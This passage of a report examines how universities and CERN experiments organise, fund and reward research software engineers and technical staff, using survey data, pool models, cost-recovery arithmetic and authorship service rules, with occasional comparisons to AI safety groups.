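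Individual programmers could adopt the name "research software engineer" before their employers had agreed to anything, whereas the Technician Commitment began with promises from employers. According to its *About us* page, the Commitment now has more than 150 signatory and supporter organisations. In an article for its ninth anniversary, it reported that it had reviewed over 100 institutional submissions containing more than 3,500 actions. That total measures activity, and a university could complete many actions without promoting any technicians. The initiative's own seven-year review found real cultural change but a continuing need for advocacy.

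By then the Technician Commitment covered "technicians, technologists and skills specialists", a description that could include many research software engineers. A university can therefore use both approaches. A new safety group may not need separate job categories. METR's shared title of technical staff avoids a dispute about rank, although it doesn't settle who gets credit for a paper.

### Contracts, promotion, pay and diversity

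The Software Sustainability Institute and its partners have surveyed research software engineers for about ten years. The latest round drew over 950 responses from 55 countries. In June, Donnay (2026) announced in *RSE Survey Data Release* that the full data were available and detailed analyses would follow over the next year. The tables in the institute's *Current employment* compare the previous two rounds, 2018 and 2022, and show a marked change in Britain.

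| British respondents | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post, paid from the institution's core budget | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Permanent post, paid from project money | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| Fixed-term post, paid from project money | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| Fixed-term post, paid from the core budget | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| Salary of £58,172 or more | 8.1% | 14.3% |

Permanent posts rose from 47 to 67 percent of the total. This is the campaign's best measured success, but the 2022 figure comes from only 163 volunteers in Britain. Engineers in established groups were probably more likely both to hear of the survey and to have permanent posts. Some of the permanent jobs are less secure than they sound, because the employer still has to find the engineer another project when the funding runs out. Even so, an employer that offers a permanent post takes on a risk that the engineer would otherwise bear.

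An association does not guarantee the same result in other countries. In Germany, where research software engineers organised in 2016, about 30 percent of survey respondents had permanent posts in 2022, up from 25 percent in 2018. National employment practices probably explain part of the difference between countries.

Pay improved less clearly. In 2022 the largest group of British respondents, 44 percent, earned between £32,277 and £43,325, the same band as the typical respondent in 2018. Because the survey used the same salary bands in both years, ordinary annual rises would have moved some people into a higher band without a promotion. Only 14 percent earned £58,172 or more in 2022, whereas nearly a third of developers in industry had already earned over £60,000 in 2017.

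Individual posts can still closely resemble those the founders complained about. In March 2025 the University of Southampton's *Research Engineer* (2025) offered a fixed-term contract at £36,130 to £44,128 to work on a study of how to improve the recognition and development of research software engineers.

Promotion is harder to measure. A group of ten or fifteen engineers needs both senior and junior posts, so its members have a chance of promotion. British universities appointed the first professors of research software engineering in 2018. The higher share of well-paid respondents in 2022 is consistent with more senior jobs, but inflation could also explain it. Career paths were not yet standardised in 2023, when Katz and Hettrick predicted that they mostly would be by 2030.

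The Society of Research Software Engineering still lists contract length, career paths and pay standards among the aims of a policy group it formed in 2025–26. Barclay (2025), in *Early Career Perspectives on Career and Skills in Research Software*, described the profession as often misunderstood and "discovered by accident". Hettrick was too optimistic in forecasting in 2016 that, within a few years, hiring a research software engineer would be as common as hiring a postdoc.

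The profession also remains mostly male. The *2026 International RSE Survey* (Donnay, 2026) puts the share of men at 79 percent, based on earlier rounds of the survey. The society runs a mentoring scheme and collects accounts of unusual routes into the job, but a single percentage can't show whether these efforts are working.

Donnay also reported that about a quarter of research software engineers had come to their current role from industry, which qualifies the founders' claim about contract programmers. Some of these people surely had research degrees, and a long-term post gives a newcomer time to learn how researchers work. But a background in industry evidently doesn't rule someone out, and the trouble with contractors may have had as much to do with their short contracts as with the programmers themselves.

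### Which steps needed a national funder

Choosing a name, writing a short paper and counting job advertisements cost very little and needed no special grant. A professional society or a few universities could have done the same, but the people who did this work had the support of a publicly funded institute. The Institute for Research Software lists core funding of £4.4 million from EPSRC for its first phase, £3.5 million from three councils for its second, £6.8 million from seven councils for its third, and £8.1 million from UK Research and Innovation, the councils' umbrella body, for its current phase. Most of this money went on other work, including training and advice, but some paid people to keep campaigning after the workshop.

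The conference needed public money mainly at the beginning. By 2025 it was producing a surplus, which helped the society support other events. The society still relies on volunteers and on staff time donated by the institute, so its low membership fee does not cover the full cost of running it.

National funding probably sped up the creation of engineering groups, but not every group needed it. UCL started its group three years before the first fellowships, and seven fellowships cannot directly account for groups at 40 universities. Each fellowship paid two people's salaries for five years, which gave the fellow time to find clients and show demand before the group had to support itself. A charitable funder could fund an AI safety group on the same terms, for two and a half times as long as Imperial's 24-month engineering contract.

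Universities could not change the rules on grants without the funders. In 2017 software specialists did not attract overheads, the additional money that a grant provides towards a university's general costs. Brett and colleagues pointed out that an applicant could increase the university's income by describing the same person as a researcher. Review panels, made up of researchers, also tended to prefer researchers in a proposal. The new job title could therefore cost a university money. Permanent contracts, by contrast, depended mainly on whether a university would keep paying an engineer between grants.

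## How a shared pool of research software engineers is run and paid for

A university can more easily keep an engineer between grants if many research groups share the cost. Hettrick pointed out that few groups are large enough to employ a research software engineer full time, but nearly all need help from one. A shared pool divides its engineers' time among the groups.

Katz, Choi and colleagues (2016) observed in *Report on the Third Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* that a single group's need for engineering, and its funding for it, come and go within a research cycle. Suppose that each of eight groups needs a full-time engineer in 40 percent of months, and that the busy months fall at random. An engineer who worked for only one group would be idle 60 percent of the time. If all eight groups shared three engineers, those engineers would be busy about 85 percent of the time.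 But in about two months out of five, more than three groups would need an engineer at once, so some would have to wait.

Groups in one field often depend on the same funders and can run short of money together, so their busy and quiet months can coincide. A university-wide pool is better protected against a bad year in one field, but engineers in a pool that serves only physics or only biology would know more of the science. Katz, Choi and colleagues had no clear answer about how large a pool should be.

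Pools also suit jobs that are too short to advertise. James Hetherington, who had worked as a postdoc and then in commercial software, started UCL's group in 2012 and ran it like a startup, doing projects for free at first to win researchers' trust. According to the Society of Research Software Engineering's *UCL* (2018), he found plenty of work lasting three or six months, which is too short to hire a good postdoc for, and unspent money on grants whose staff had left early. To persuade university managers, he advised talking about the grant money they were wasting on software that nobody kept, because "nobody cares" about better jobs for programmers.

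### A request from proposal to upkeep

The Institute of Computing for Climate Science (ICCS) at the University of Cambridge publishes its application procedure in unusual detail. ICCS's *Resource Allocation* asks researchers to discuss a project with an engineer or director before they apply. If the software already exists, the engineers can review it then, so that the proposal includes specific repairs. The researcher then submits a form that lists the work plan, the collaborators and how much time each will give.

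A board made up of directors, senior engineers and outside members meets every quarter to judge requests on scientific and technical quality, expected results (including the quality of the software), urgency and the work plan. A request has to reach a minimum on every criterion. The board can accept a project immediately, accept it but wait for suitable engineers, return it for revision or reject it.

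Accepted projects usually get half to one and a half engineers for 3 to 12 months. ICCS counts one person working two days a week as half an engineer, and two people each working two days a week as one engineer. Katz, Choi and colleagues had recommended a similar pattern, in which two engineers each spend 40 percent of their time on a project. They thought an engineer needed at least three months on a project to learn the science, but might find it hard to leave after too long.

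During the project, the principal investigator sets priorities with the engineers, and directors review progress every month. ICCS can recall engineers for urgent work elsewhere, though it expects to do this rarely. If an engineer falls ill or resigns, the project goes back into the selection process as an urgent request.

Researchers who have never worked with an engineer may not know what to expect, so the University of Manchester's engineers wrote down what each side should do for the other and how to raise problems. A joint advisory group with academics approved the document in January 2026. University of Manchester Research IT's *RSE Department Commitments to Researchers* (2026) describes it as guidance mainly for newcomers on both sides.

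ICCS keeps the handover short, because the code and the record of progress should already be on GitHub. It also expects the researchers to have learned better habits from the engineers. Maintenance is the weakest part of the procedure. A group that needs more help has to submit a new request, so repairs to old software compete with new science for the same engineers. Researchers probably have to fix most later faults themselves.

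### Princeton's long partnerships

Princeton University's pool assigns each engineer to one partner for years. It began in December 2016 with one manager and one engineer. *An RSE Group Model* (Cosden, 2022) reported 18 full-time staff by September 2022. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim, 2026) reports that the group has since grown to 36 engineers in 23 academic units, with four directors.

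Princeton calls for proposals when central money becomes available. A prospective partner writes a one-page letter, meets the pool's leaders and then submits a proposal of up to three pages. Cosden, who directs the group, noticed that proposals improved once the letter and the meeting came first. A faculty committee judges proposals mainly on scientific impact, a clear need for an engineer's skills and achievable deliverables. It gives less weight to training for students, usefulness beyond the first project and what will happen to the software after the project ends.

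The partner may be a department, a research centre or a single principal investigator. It typically pays between nothing and half of the engineer's cost for one to three years, and the university pays the rest. If everyone is satisfied at the end, the partnership can continue indefinitely. Otherwise the pool looks for another partner, and the engineer remains a permanent employee. Cosden found that this permanence often mattered in recruitment.

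At Princeton, a partner can also pay an engineer's whole cost and employ them in its own department. These engineers join the pool's activities, but their contracts may end with the funding. Princeton's January 2026 job posting, *Research Software Engineer II*, also offered a fixed term of three years, on an initiative whose subjects include AI safety and evaluation.

Engineers spend about 85 percent of their time on the partner's work. The other 15 percent goes to the pool and to professional development. This includes a 90-minute group meeting every two weeks, reviews of each other's code and occasional "sprints", in which two to four engineers spend one to three days on a difficult problem. When the partner is a department, its faculty usually compete for the engineer's time in cycles of six to nine months.

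Princeton's engineers are both pooled and embedded. An embedded engineer works inside one research group for a long period, and without a pool may have nobody nearby to check the code or give technical advice. Cosden observed that engineers could contribute much more deeply after one or two years with the same partner, which is a good reason for long assignments, although he gave no measurements.

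Long assignments also make a project dependent on one person. When that person leaves, work can stop until the university hires and trains a replacement. It is also very hard to move an engineer to a partner they would suit better.

### UCL and Manchester assign engineers by project

UCL runs a much larger operation, and most of its engineers have several shorter assignments at once. Richard Darst, who works on research computing at Aalto University in Finland, visited to see what his own university could learn. His *RSE report from visiting University College London Advanced Research Computing* puts the centre at about 120 people in 2025. About 60 of them were in the team that works with researchers, which includes data scientists and project managers as well as engineers. Staff usually stay on a project for months, often in pairs of a senior and a junior colleague.

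UCL employs these people permanently because it expects new projects to replace those that end. It knows the demand well enough to have approval to hire six people a year before it knows what they will work on. The centre also helps research groups recruit their own engineers. These engineers work inside the group, perhaps with the title of postdoc, and can join the centre permanently when the funding ends if the work has gone well. Darst thought that without this kind of career plan, hiring an engineer into a group was only slightly different from hiring a postdoc.

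*Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (Katz, McHenry and colleagues, 2019) compares Manchester's pool with groups at Illinois and Notre Dame. Manchester founded its pool in late 2014 and had 23 engineers by March 2019. Its projects ranged from a few days to more than ten years. The engineers found that one day a week (0.2 of a full-time post) was about the least that was useful to a project. Most assignments took about half of someone's time, which made it easy to move people. When one project unexpectedly needed a website instead of a phone app, the pool replaced the mobile developer with a web developer at short notice.

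| | Princeton | UCL | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 engineers (2026) | About 60 staff working with researchers (2025) | 23 engineers (2019) |
| Usual assignment | One partner for one to three years or longer | Usually more than one project, for months | About half time, for weeks to years |
| Who pays | Partner and university, or partner alone | Mostly the projects | Projects, with university money for support and training |
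| When a project ends | The pool finds another partner | The engineer moves to another project | The IT department guarantees the salary |

For a group that needs one piece of software built, the project model is cheaper and gives access to more kinds of skill. The Princeton model is better for research whose questions and code change together over several years, because its engineers have time to learn the field. Katz and colleagues saw a risk that engineers on short projects may never absorb the science and that those on long projects may become isolated from their colleagues.

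### Charging for an engineer's day

Many pools depend on cost recovery, which means charging users for the engineers' time. In 2019 the University of Manchester charged its own grants a day rate that covered salary, taxes and pension. For outside grants it followed national costing rules, which add a share of the university's general costs, such as buildings. In both cases it spread the cost of the whole team across all projects, so managers could change which engineer worked on a project without changing the budget.

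The University of St Andrews gives priority to projects whose grants include time for named engineers (*Working with us*). This secures particular people for the project but presumably makes them harder to replace. Notre Dame billed researchers by the hour, so they paid only for the time they used, but the rate included overheads that made a programmer seem expensive compared with a student or postdoc.

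In a hypothetical pool, an engineer costs £90,000 a year, including pension, employer's taxes, equipment and a share of the managers' time. For comparison, a UCL job advertisement from July 2026 offered a permanent post at £43,981 to £52,586, before these extra costs. After holidays the engineer has 220 working days, and the pool expects to charge for 165 of them, leaving 55 for training, meetings, new proposals and upkeep. The day rate is £90,000 ÷ 165, or about £545. A research group that wanted the engineer two days a week for six months would pay for 44 days, or about £24,000.

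The pool runs short of money if it sells fewer days than it planned. Selling 132 days of an engineer's time brings in £72,000, which leaves the pool £18,000 short. If the same happens with all eight engineers in a pool, the shortfall is £144,000.

| Days charged per engineer | Share of 220 days | Result for a pool of eight at about £545 a day | Day rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 85% | £96,000 surplus | £481 |
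| 176 | 80% | £48,000 surplus | £511 |
| 165 | 75% | £0 | £545 |
| 132 | 60% | £144,000 shortfall | £682 |

The pool could raise its rate to £682 to cover the shortfall, but a 25 percent increase might drive away more customers and leave it worse off. Its costs are almost all salaries, which it has promised to pay whether or not there is work. A pool therefore needs a reserve or an employer willing to cover its losses. The shortfall in the example equals the annual cost of 1.6 engineers, so a small pool with no reserve might have to let someone go after one bad year.

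The managers also have to promise engineers' time before they know which grants will succeed. N8 CIR, a computing partnership of northern English universities, reported around 2020 that Durham University let each engineer commit at most 40 percent of their time to one grant and 80 percent in total. If every proposal then under review had won funding, each engineer would have had work for 120 percent of their time. The figure would have been 60 percent, as in the bottom row of the table, if half of that work had been funded. A few decisions by outside reviewers could therefore have left the pool overworked or short of money.

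### Gaps, upkeep, queues and departures

Universities have several ways to keep paying engineers between grants. Manchester's IT department guaranteed the salaries of the engineers in its pool. Notre Dame's software group had no permanent funding of its own in 2019 but still gave its programmers permanent posts. To limit the risk, it generally hired only when it was sure of six to eight months of funding. American grant holders meeting in 2024 suggested that the National Science Foundation cover the cost for the first three years and the university cover it after that, according to *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025).

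A guarantee for existing staff may not cover every new post. In early 2026, the University of Manchester advertised a 24-month contract at £46,049, although half of the role was in the support service, which the university itself paid for in 2019.

The charging system also encourages managers to sell days they had set aside for other work. In the illustrative pool of eight, charging for 176 days per engineer instead of 165 brings in another £48,000. Each engineer then has 11 fewer days for training or repairs, and nobody may notice the effects for a year or two. Few grants pay for upkeep directly. *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (2026) describes a gap between grants for new software and grants for large established packages. Katz, Choi and colleagues put the success rate at 4 percent for the money EPSRC offered for software as infrastructure in the 2010s.

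The group at the University of Illinois had the most convincing answer to this problem. Its engineers looked for needs that several projects shared and built general software to meet them. Each new project then paid to improve the same code, and the group could maintain it after any one grant ended. Programmers who created widely useful software had a choice of projects, which made their jobs more secure. Working this way, the group grew from three people to more than 20 in ten years. The method works only where projects overlap, and someone senior has to spend time looking for the overlaps.

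Grants seldom pay for that kind of management. Until Manchester's pool reorganised in early 2019, one person found all the work, ran all the projects and managed every engineer. Six senior engineers then gave half their time to management, the equivalent of three full-time people in a group of 23. The problem returned as the group took on more. In *Announcing the new Deputy Head of RSE*, Harwood (2025) explained that improvements were waiting for his review, and he appointed a deputy. The deputy coordinates several internal groups, one of which checks the security and condition of software the pool has already delivered.

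When a pool has too much work, researchers have to wait. A researcher who missed the ICCS deadline of 18 August 2026 by a day would wait about four and a half months, until 4 January 2027, for a regular project to start. ICCS considers urgent requests at any time, but accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and when engineers are available. At Princeton, the wait depended on new funding. In January 2023, Cosden (2023) expected the next call for proposals in November, give or take three months. A long queue shows that researchers value the service, but those with a publication deadline may write poor software themselves while they wait.

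Companies also recruit research software engineers. Princeton responded in November 2022 with a new career ladder, which ran from associate to principal engineer and let senior people advance without becoming managers. An outside consultant compared salaries with the market, and the university raised some of them. Approving a new post could take several months before the change, and afterward it took weeks.

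Cosden and colleagues reported total turnover of 70 percent over a five-year period before the change and about 7 percent over a three-year period after it. In the first period, six people left for other employers from a group that averaged 8.7 engineers, or about 14 percent a year. In the second, two left from a group that averaged 28.8, or just over 2 percent a year. Retention clearly improved, though the numbers are small and Cosden and colleagues did not attribute all of the improvement to the ladder. Many of the engineers had only recently arrived, and technology companies began laying off many workers at about the same time.

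Even with a career ladder, a Princeton engineer who wants to lead a team may have to change projects, because some projects need only one engineer or can't afford a more senior one. The engineer then gives up the knowledge of the field that made the long partnership valuable.

### Cuts and reorganisations

A technical team that depends on outside projects can lose staff when those projects end. After a merger in 2004, much of the University of Manchester's research computing staff worked on national services and grants. As those ended, "many people and much expertise left the University", according to a history by University of Manchester Research IT. The university's present pool of research software engineers was formed later.

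Clear examples of universities closing a pool in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The nearest British case is a reorganisation at the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, a research institute that set up a group of six engineers in 2024 and moved it into a larger digital research group in 2025. The team kept its name and continued to work across the institute.

American cuts have been more severe, but they affected different kinds of organisation. Higher Ed Dive reported that Carnegie Mellon University laid off 75 people at its Software Engineering Institute, 10 percent of the staff. The university blamed changing federal priorities and the institute's unusual dependence on federal money, but said its own finances for the 2026 fiscal year were strong. The institute is a federally funded research centre, not a pool for the university's researchers, but the case shows that a wealthy parent institution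 may not replace lost outside income.

In December 2025 the US Research Software Engineer Association protested against an announced plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its letter, *The Proposed Dismantling of the National Center for Atmospheric Research* (2025), argued that no single university could sustain the centre's aircraft and supercomputing. A university pool that relied on a national centre for computing or software would face new costs if the centre closed, even if the pool's own budget stayed the same.

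British universities are also cutting thousands of jobs. Times Higher Education's *UK university redundancies* (2025), a list last updated in July 2026, includes about 200 expected losses at Sussex, 190 at Dundee and 150 at Exeter. The list counts jobs by university, so the loss of two or three engineers would not show up. A pool can shrink without redundancies if managers leave posts empty when people resign.

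### Schmidt's software centres

A donor can pay for a team of engineers before any research group has won a grant. In January 2022 Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, launched the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. According to GeekWire's *University of Washington joins $40M campaign to enlist more software engineers*, four universities (Washington, Cambridge, Georgia Tech and Johns Hopkins) would each receive $2 million a year for five years. Georgia Tech argued, much as the British campaigners had, that ordinary grants treat software as a by-product, so a typical project can't afford a professional engineer's time.

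Schmidt Futures gave each centre a faculty director, an engineering lead and a team of engineers and computational scientists, whom the universities would select. The engineers were to write code that researchers could use and extend for several years. The first responsibility of ICCS, the Cambridge centre, was to climate modelling teams that Schmidt Futures also funded. Other researchers have to pay for its engineers from their grants. Schmidt Futures thus gave ICCS its basic income and a group of users with related problems, which made it easier for the engineers to build up knowledge of one field.

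The University of Washington's centre invites proposals for pilot projects on AI workflows and lists the National Science Foundation alongside Schmidt among its collaborators (eScience Institute, *University of Washington Scientific Software Engineering Center*). In April 2026 the university was also recommending the centre as a partner on funded research projects in any field (CSDE, *New UW Data Science and AI Accelerator Accepting Summer 2026 Proposals*, 2026). Five years of Schmidt funding from the launch would end in about 2027, and income from other funders would help the centre continue if Schmidt's money stopped.

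Schmidt Sciences' *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software* describes the programme's aims but does not evaluate its results. In mid-2026 the organisation's website still listed the programme and linked to a general impact report for 2025. ICCS asks its researchers for feedback and tracks publications, citations, the use of software outside the original team and the careers of people it has worked with. These records could show whether people used the software, but not what the same researchers would have achieved without the engineers.

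### Whether the groups improve research

The best evidence for pools is that researchers keep paying for them. Heidelberg University started its software centre in late 2020 with three engineers and seed money. By early 2025 it had 11 engineers, and *A research software engineering department at a German university* (Keegan, Kempf and Ulusoy, 2025) attributes the growth to outside funding. Researchers who spend their own grants on engineers presumably expect something useful in return. Demand is weaker evidence at Princeton because some partners there pay nothing.

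Most judgements of these groups' quality come from the people who run them. Katz and colleagues concluded that pooled engineers cost more but write better, more maintainable code and preserve knowledge that would otherwise leave with postdocs. Their reasons are plausible, and three universities reached similar arrangements independently. But all four co-authors worked at the universities they compared, two at Illinois and one each at Manchester and Notre Dame, and they did not compare projects with and without engineers.

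This comparison is difficult because much of an engineer's value comes from preventing errors. Katz, Choi and colleagues considered measuring productivity, software use and success in winning grants. They concluded that measuring how clean code is, and the productivity that results, was an unsolved problem. Cohen, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Four Pillars of Research Software Engineering*, called it crucial to measure whether these groups save time and money and improve research, and wrote that "more of this evidence is needed".

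Little had changed by 2025. *Reproducibility and Open Science in Lattice Quantum Field Theory* (2025) argues that specialists should be faster at software and data work than researchers who each do it alone, but concedes that it is too early to say definitively whether using specialists produces more science for the same money. There does not seem to be even an equivalent for research software groups of Conti and Liu's study, which followed technicians and publications in MIT laboratories for 35 years.

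Pools could use their own queues to make a better comparison. ICCS sometimes accepts a project but postpones it because no suitable engineer is free. Postponed projects have passed the same review as those that start immediately, so comparing the two over the following months would be fairer than comparing groups that wanted an engineer with groups that did not. The comparison would still be biased, because the board assigns engineers to higher-ranked projects first. Choosing by lot among projects with nearly equal scores would remove most of that bias.

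## How CERN and its experiments get their technical work done

A shared pool lets researchers hand technical work to engineers. The big particle physics experiments at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, have engineers too, but also expect researchers to do technical work in return for authorship.

### The laboratory and the experiments

CERN operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring in which beams of protons collide. ATLAS and CMS are the two largest detectors on the ring, and also the names of the collaborations that built them and analyse their data. Each collaboration has thousands of members, most of whom are employed by universities and research institutes elsewhere rather than by CERN. CERN's own staff run the accelerators, the site and the central computing services.

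CERN has more than 2,500 staff. Most are engineers, applied scientists and technicians, and only a few percent are research physicists. LHC Closer's *CERN in short*, which reproduces text from CERN's website, reports about 12,000 visiting researchers from over 70 countries, or half of the world's particle physicists.

CERN (2015) divides its personnel into people it employs and associated members, such as visiting researchers and students. Every five years, CERN reviews pay by comparing staff salaries with those in its main recruitment market, and its graduates' stipends with those at similar research institutes. For associated members, it reviews only an allowance towards the high cost of living around Geneva. Home institutions pay visiting researchers' salaries.

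The experiments have separate budgets. The CMS collaboration signed an agreement with its funding agencies on how to divide the cost and work of maintaining and operating its detector (CMS 2002). It still relies on CERN for things that every experiment needs. The collaboration was very satisfied with CERN's computing services, including networks, databases and Linux support (CMS 2022).

### Service work from joining to yearly duties

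A collaboration makes technical duties, known as service work, a condition of membership. These duties include watching the detector while it runs, calibrating it, checking the data and maintaining the software. The collaboration can't order a university professor to do this work because it doesn't pay the professor's salary.

ATLAS's *Collaboration membership* describes how a university group joins. The group usually works with an existing member institution for about a year before applying. It must show that it has permanent staff, typically more than one faculty member, and a plan for long-term involvement. The Collaboration Board, on which every institution has one vote, then decides whether to admit it. The new member makes an entry contribution, part of which can be software or firmware instead of money. Groups too small to join alone can form a cluster, which has one vote and meets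 its obligations jointly.

Each new researcher then has to qualify as an author. In CMS this requires at least a year of membership and, for anyone who registered after 1 July 2025, four months of service work. People who registered earlier had to do six months, according to CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website*. For physicists and engineers, someone must also have paid the maintenance fee. CMS then adds the person to the author list automatically unless their team leader prevents it.

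In ATLAS, the newcomer completes a qualification project, whose details the relevant project leader must approve. *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification*, a list from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, includes software for validating measurements of jets (narrow sprays of particles). Another project turns layouts of a new tracking detector into engineering design files. A newcomer can do this kind of work without first understanding the whole experiment.

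The obligation continues after people qualify to sign papers. Under the CMS constitution (CMS, 2015), an institute's duties grow with the number of its people eligible to sign. CMS counts them each autumn and sets the duties for the following calendar year. The team leader divides the work within the group, so a student may do part of a professor's share.

ATLAS charges about 10,000 Swiss francs a year towards maintenance and operation for each author with a doctorate, and nothing for students. A university with four such authors and four doctoral students would pay about 40,000 francs a year. ATLAS counts a student as 0.75 of a person for operational tasks, so the same group would owe seven people's share of shifts, data checks and similar work. New groups owe more than the normal share of this work in their first two years.

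Some duties have a points system. SPRACE's *Services and Shifts* gives the calculation for a São Paulo group in CMS. In 2013 each of the group's six authors owed 2.4 points of central shifts, or 14.4 points in all. Five points equalled a week of service work, so the group owed just under three weeks, about half a week per author. CMS also requires technical work each year. The group divided its shifts unevenly, with one member taking some every month from July 2012 to January 2013.

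CMS requires an institute to have covered each author's share of fees and duties, so an institute that falls short puts its members' authorship at risk. If an institute seems inactive, the chair of the Collaboration Board tries to contact it, and may then ask a regional representative and the resources manager to suggest what to do. Expulsion requires a full discussion, a quorum of one third of the eligible institutes and two thirds of the votes cast. This procedure is too demanding for small shortfalls, which probably end in negotiation.

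CMS engineers can sign physics papers on the same terms as physicists. The authorship rules do not mention technicians, so a technician would presumably need an exception to sign a particular paper.

ATLAS also admits technical associate institutes, which work for several years on a project such as electronics or software. They pay no fees and don't have to work shifts, but their members sign only technical papers about their own project. Before an institute gets this status, it has to agree with CERN on who will own and maintain the results. The part of ATLAS that uses the equipment or software is normally responsible for its long-term upkeep.

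### Why researchers accept the duties

The LHC experiments can require service work because researchers can't collect LHC data anywhere else. An institute that left CMS for ATLAS would face much the same obligations there. Few AI safety groups control anything so hard to replace, so they would find it harder to require service work.

CERN's funding also lets it make long commitments. Its 25 member states support it under a convention from the 1950s, so it does not have to win a new grant every few years to keep the accelerators running. This support costs an average of about €2 per inhabitant a year, according to LHC Closer. The experiments' funding is less secure because their members depend on universities and national funding agencies.

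Researchers also need to believe that years of technical work will lead to results they can share in. CMS formed in the early 1990s but dates its first physics paper to 2010, so some physicists spent a large part of their careers building the detector before any physics papers came out. To make up for this, CMS lets them keep signing papers after they retire or leave the field. They can sign for one year, plus four months for each year they were signing members before 2010, with the extra time capped at four years.

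The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who studied experiments at CERN for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), found that groups formed around parts of the detector and kept one another informed through constant meetings and reports. No individual could understand the whole experiment, so the collaboration took the place of the individual author. In 2015, the CMS constitution provided for six week-long gatherings a year, along with frequent general meetings.

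Peter Galison's history *Image and Logic* (1997) describes how theorists, experimenters and engineers develop a limited common vocabulary, which lets them agree on what a component must do without sharing each other's whole view of physics. A small AI safety group can usually settle the same questions in conversation, but would need more formal coordination if many groups tried to maintain the same software.

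### Software needs more than service work

Anyone with the right training can take a shift, but software needs people who know it well and stay for years. *The Critical Importance of Software for HEP* (Agapopoulou, Antel et al., 2025) reports that early-career researchers develop and maintain many of the important analysis packages in particle physics, also called high energy physics (HEP). These researchers typically have contracts of no more than a few years and get little recognition for their work on software. Without more support, packages can deteriorate until they are no longer useful. The HEP Software Foundation, through which experiments and laboratories cooperate on software, prepared the paper, and ATLAS, CMS and seven other experiments and communities endorsed it.

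Almost every experiment uses Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through a detector. Neglecting it would be expensive, because simulation takes up a large part of the experiments' computing budgets. Since 2015, improvements to Geant4 and to the experiments' own code have let ATLAS and CMS run 1.5 to 2 times as many simulations on the same computing power, with negligible loss of accuracy. Agapopoulou and colleagues still saw a need to train new Geant4 developers before the current experts retire. They also found that expertise in C++, the programming language of much of the field's core software, was becoming scarcer.

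Authorship does little to help these developers find a job. CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* lists 640 physics papers from ATLAS between 2019 and 2025, and 582 from CMS. A physicist who was an author throughout would be on most of their collaboration's papers, whether they had written essential software or only done the minimum. CMS lists authors alphabetically within each institution, so a person's position on the list doesn't show how much they contributed either. A hiring committee has to use references or conference talks to find out who did what.

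In reply to a European working group on recognition, the CMS collaboration agreed that people valued technical work less than work closer to the physics, and added, "The mere fact that we call such work 'service work' says it all." The ATLAS collaboration told the group it had set up a task force on recognition in 2013–14 and later carried out a follow-up study. It also warned against helping only young researchers, since people in mid-career and later also need recognition to advance and win funding.

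Some managers take a more favourable view of service work in computing. Letts and Piparo (2022), who presented CMS's position on computing operations, called it a powerful and cost-effective way to attract and retain talent, and considered mentoring a key part of it. But a student who enjoys this work and learns a great deal from it may still find that no university will offer a permanent post for doing it.

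Physicists have been asking for such posts for years:

- *HEP Software Foundation Community White Paper Working Group* (2018) called for a career path for young physicists willing to become software specialists, because people with limited prospects would otherwise leave.
- *The Future of High Energy Physics Software and Computing* (2022), part of American physicists' long-term planning, treated careers for computational researchers as a critical issue.
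- *On credit attribution and research software* (2026), a case study from theoretical particle physics, found considerable progress in citing software but still described recognition in authorship and careers as "an open challenge".

Physicists who write software stand to benefit from this conclusion. A count of packages that failed after a maintainer left would be stronger evidence than another appeal. Still, the complaint has persisted through nearly a decade of attention, which suggests that the problem remains unsolved.

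There is less agreement about who should fill the posts. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (2026) discusses programs that simulate particle collisions so that physicists can compare theory with data. It argues that generic software engineers, or engineers embedded from outside, cannot improve these programs on their own, because the physics, numerical methods and software structure are so interdependent. It says developers should be fully trained particle physicists first. *The PYTHIA Facility* (2026), about one of these programs, likewise asks for viable careers for researchers who work between theory, software and experiment.

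Agapopoulou and colleagues wanted dedicated groups where software and physics professionals work together, which leaves more room for engineers without a physics doctorate. Requiring the doctorate is reasonable for work on collision simulations, where a change that speeds up the code may also alter the physics. It is harder to justify for work on systems that test code or move data between computing centres. Research software engineering already draws on people from both industry and research.

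### Training and software institutes

The HEP Software Foundation and its partners have put much of their effort into training, which is easier to arrange than permanent jobs. In 2022 people still usually trained on the job, within a single project. *Software Training in High Energy Physics* (2022) describes a common curriculum that does not depend on any one experiment and ranges from basic skills to writing high-quality software that others can maintain. By 2025 more than 3,000 people in particle physics and related fields had been trained.

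The trainers have the same career problem as the software developers. Most are early-career researchers trying to establish themselves, and in 2025 field-wide training still lacked committed funding. The skills they teach are valuable outside physics too, so a good course can make a physicist both more useful to an experiment and more likely to get a better-paid job elsewhere.

One of the foundation's main partners is the Institute for Research and Innovation in Software for High Energy Physics (IRIS-HEP), which the US National Science Foundation has funded since 2018. Princeton University leads the institute, and researchers and engineers at several universities develop software for the LHC's next stage, when the experiments will collect far more data. IRIS-HEP lets some people work on software as their main job instead of fitting it around data analysis. But its money comes from fixed-term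 awards, so it cannot by itself guarantee them employment for the life of an LHC experiment.

Public funders have been slow to act on some recommendations. The 2022 American planning report called a new Department of Energy traineeship in computational particle physics a success story. The department's call for proposals had cited a report from the 2013 planning exercise, so the recommendation took about nine years to become a funding programme.

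Sharing software can reduce the number of specialists the field needs. Large experiments have their own teams to develop faster simulations, but small experiments can't afford such teams. ACTS, a toolkit for reconstructing the paths of particles, serves several experiments, so one fix can help them all. Its developers also have users in more than one collaboration, which may make their work easier for employers to notice.

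Shared tools still need people to maintain them. Agapopoulou and colleagues asked laboratories and universities to create software and computing jobs on a par with those for detector builders. Particle physicists already accept building detectors as a scientific career, so employers would be extending an existing kind of career to software.

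## How genome centres organised technicians, software teams and core facilities

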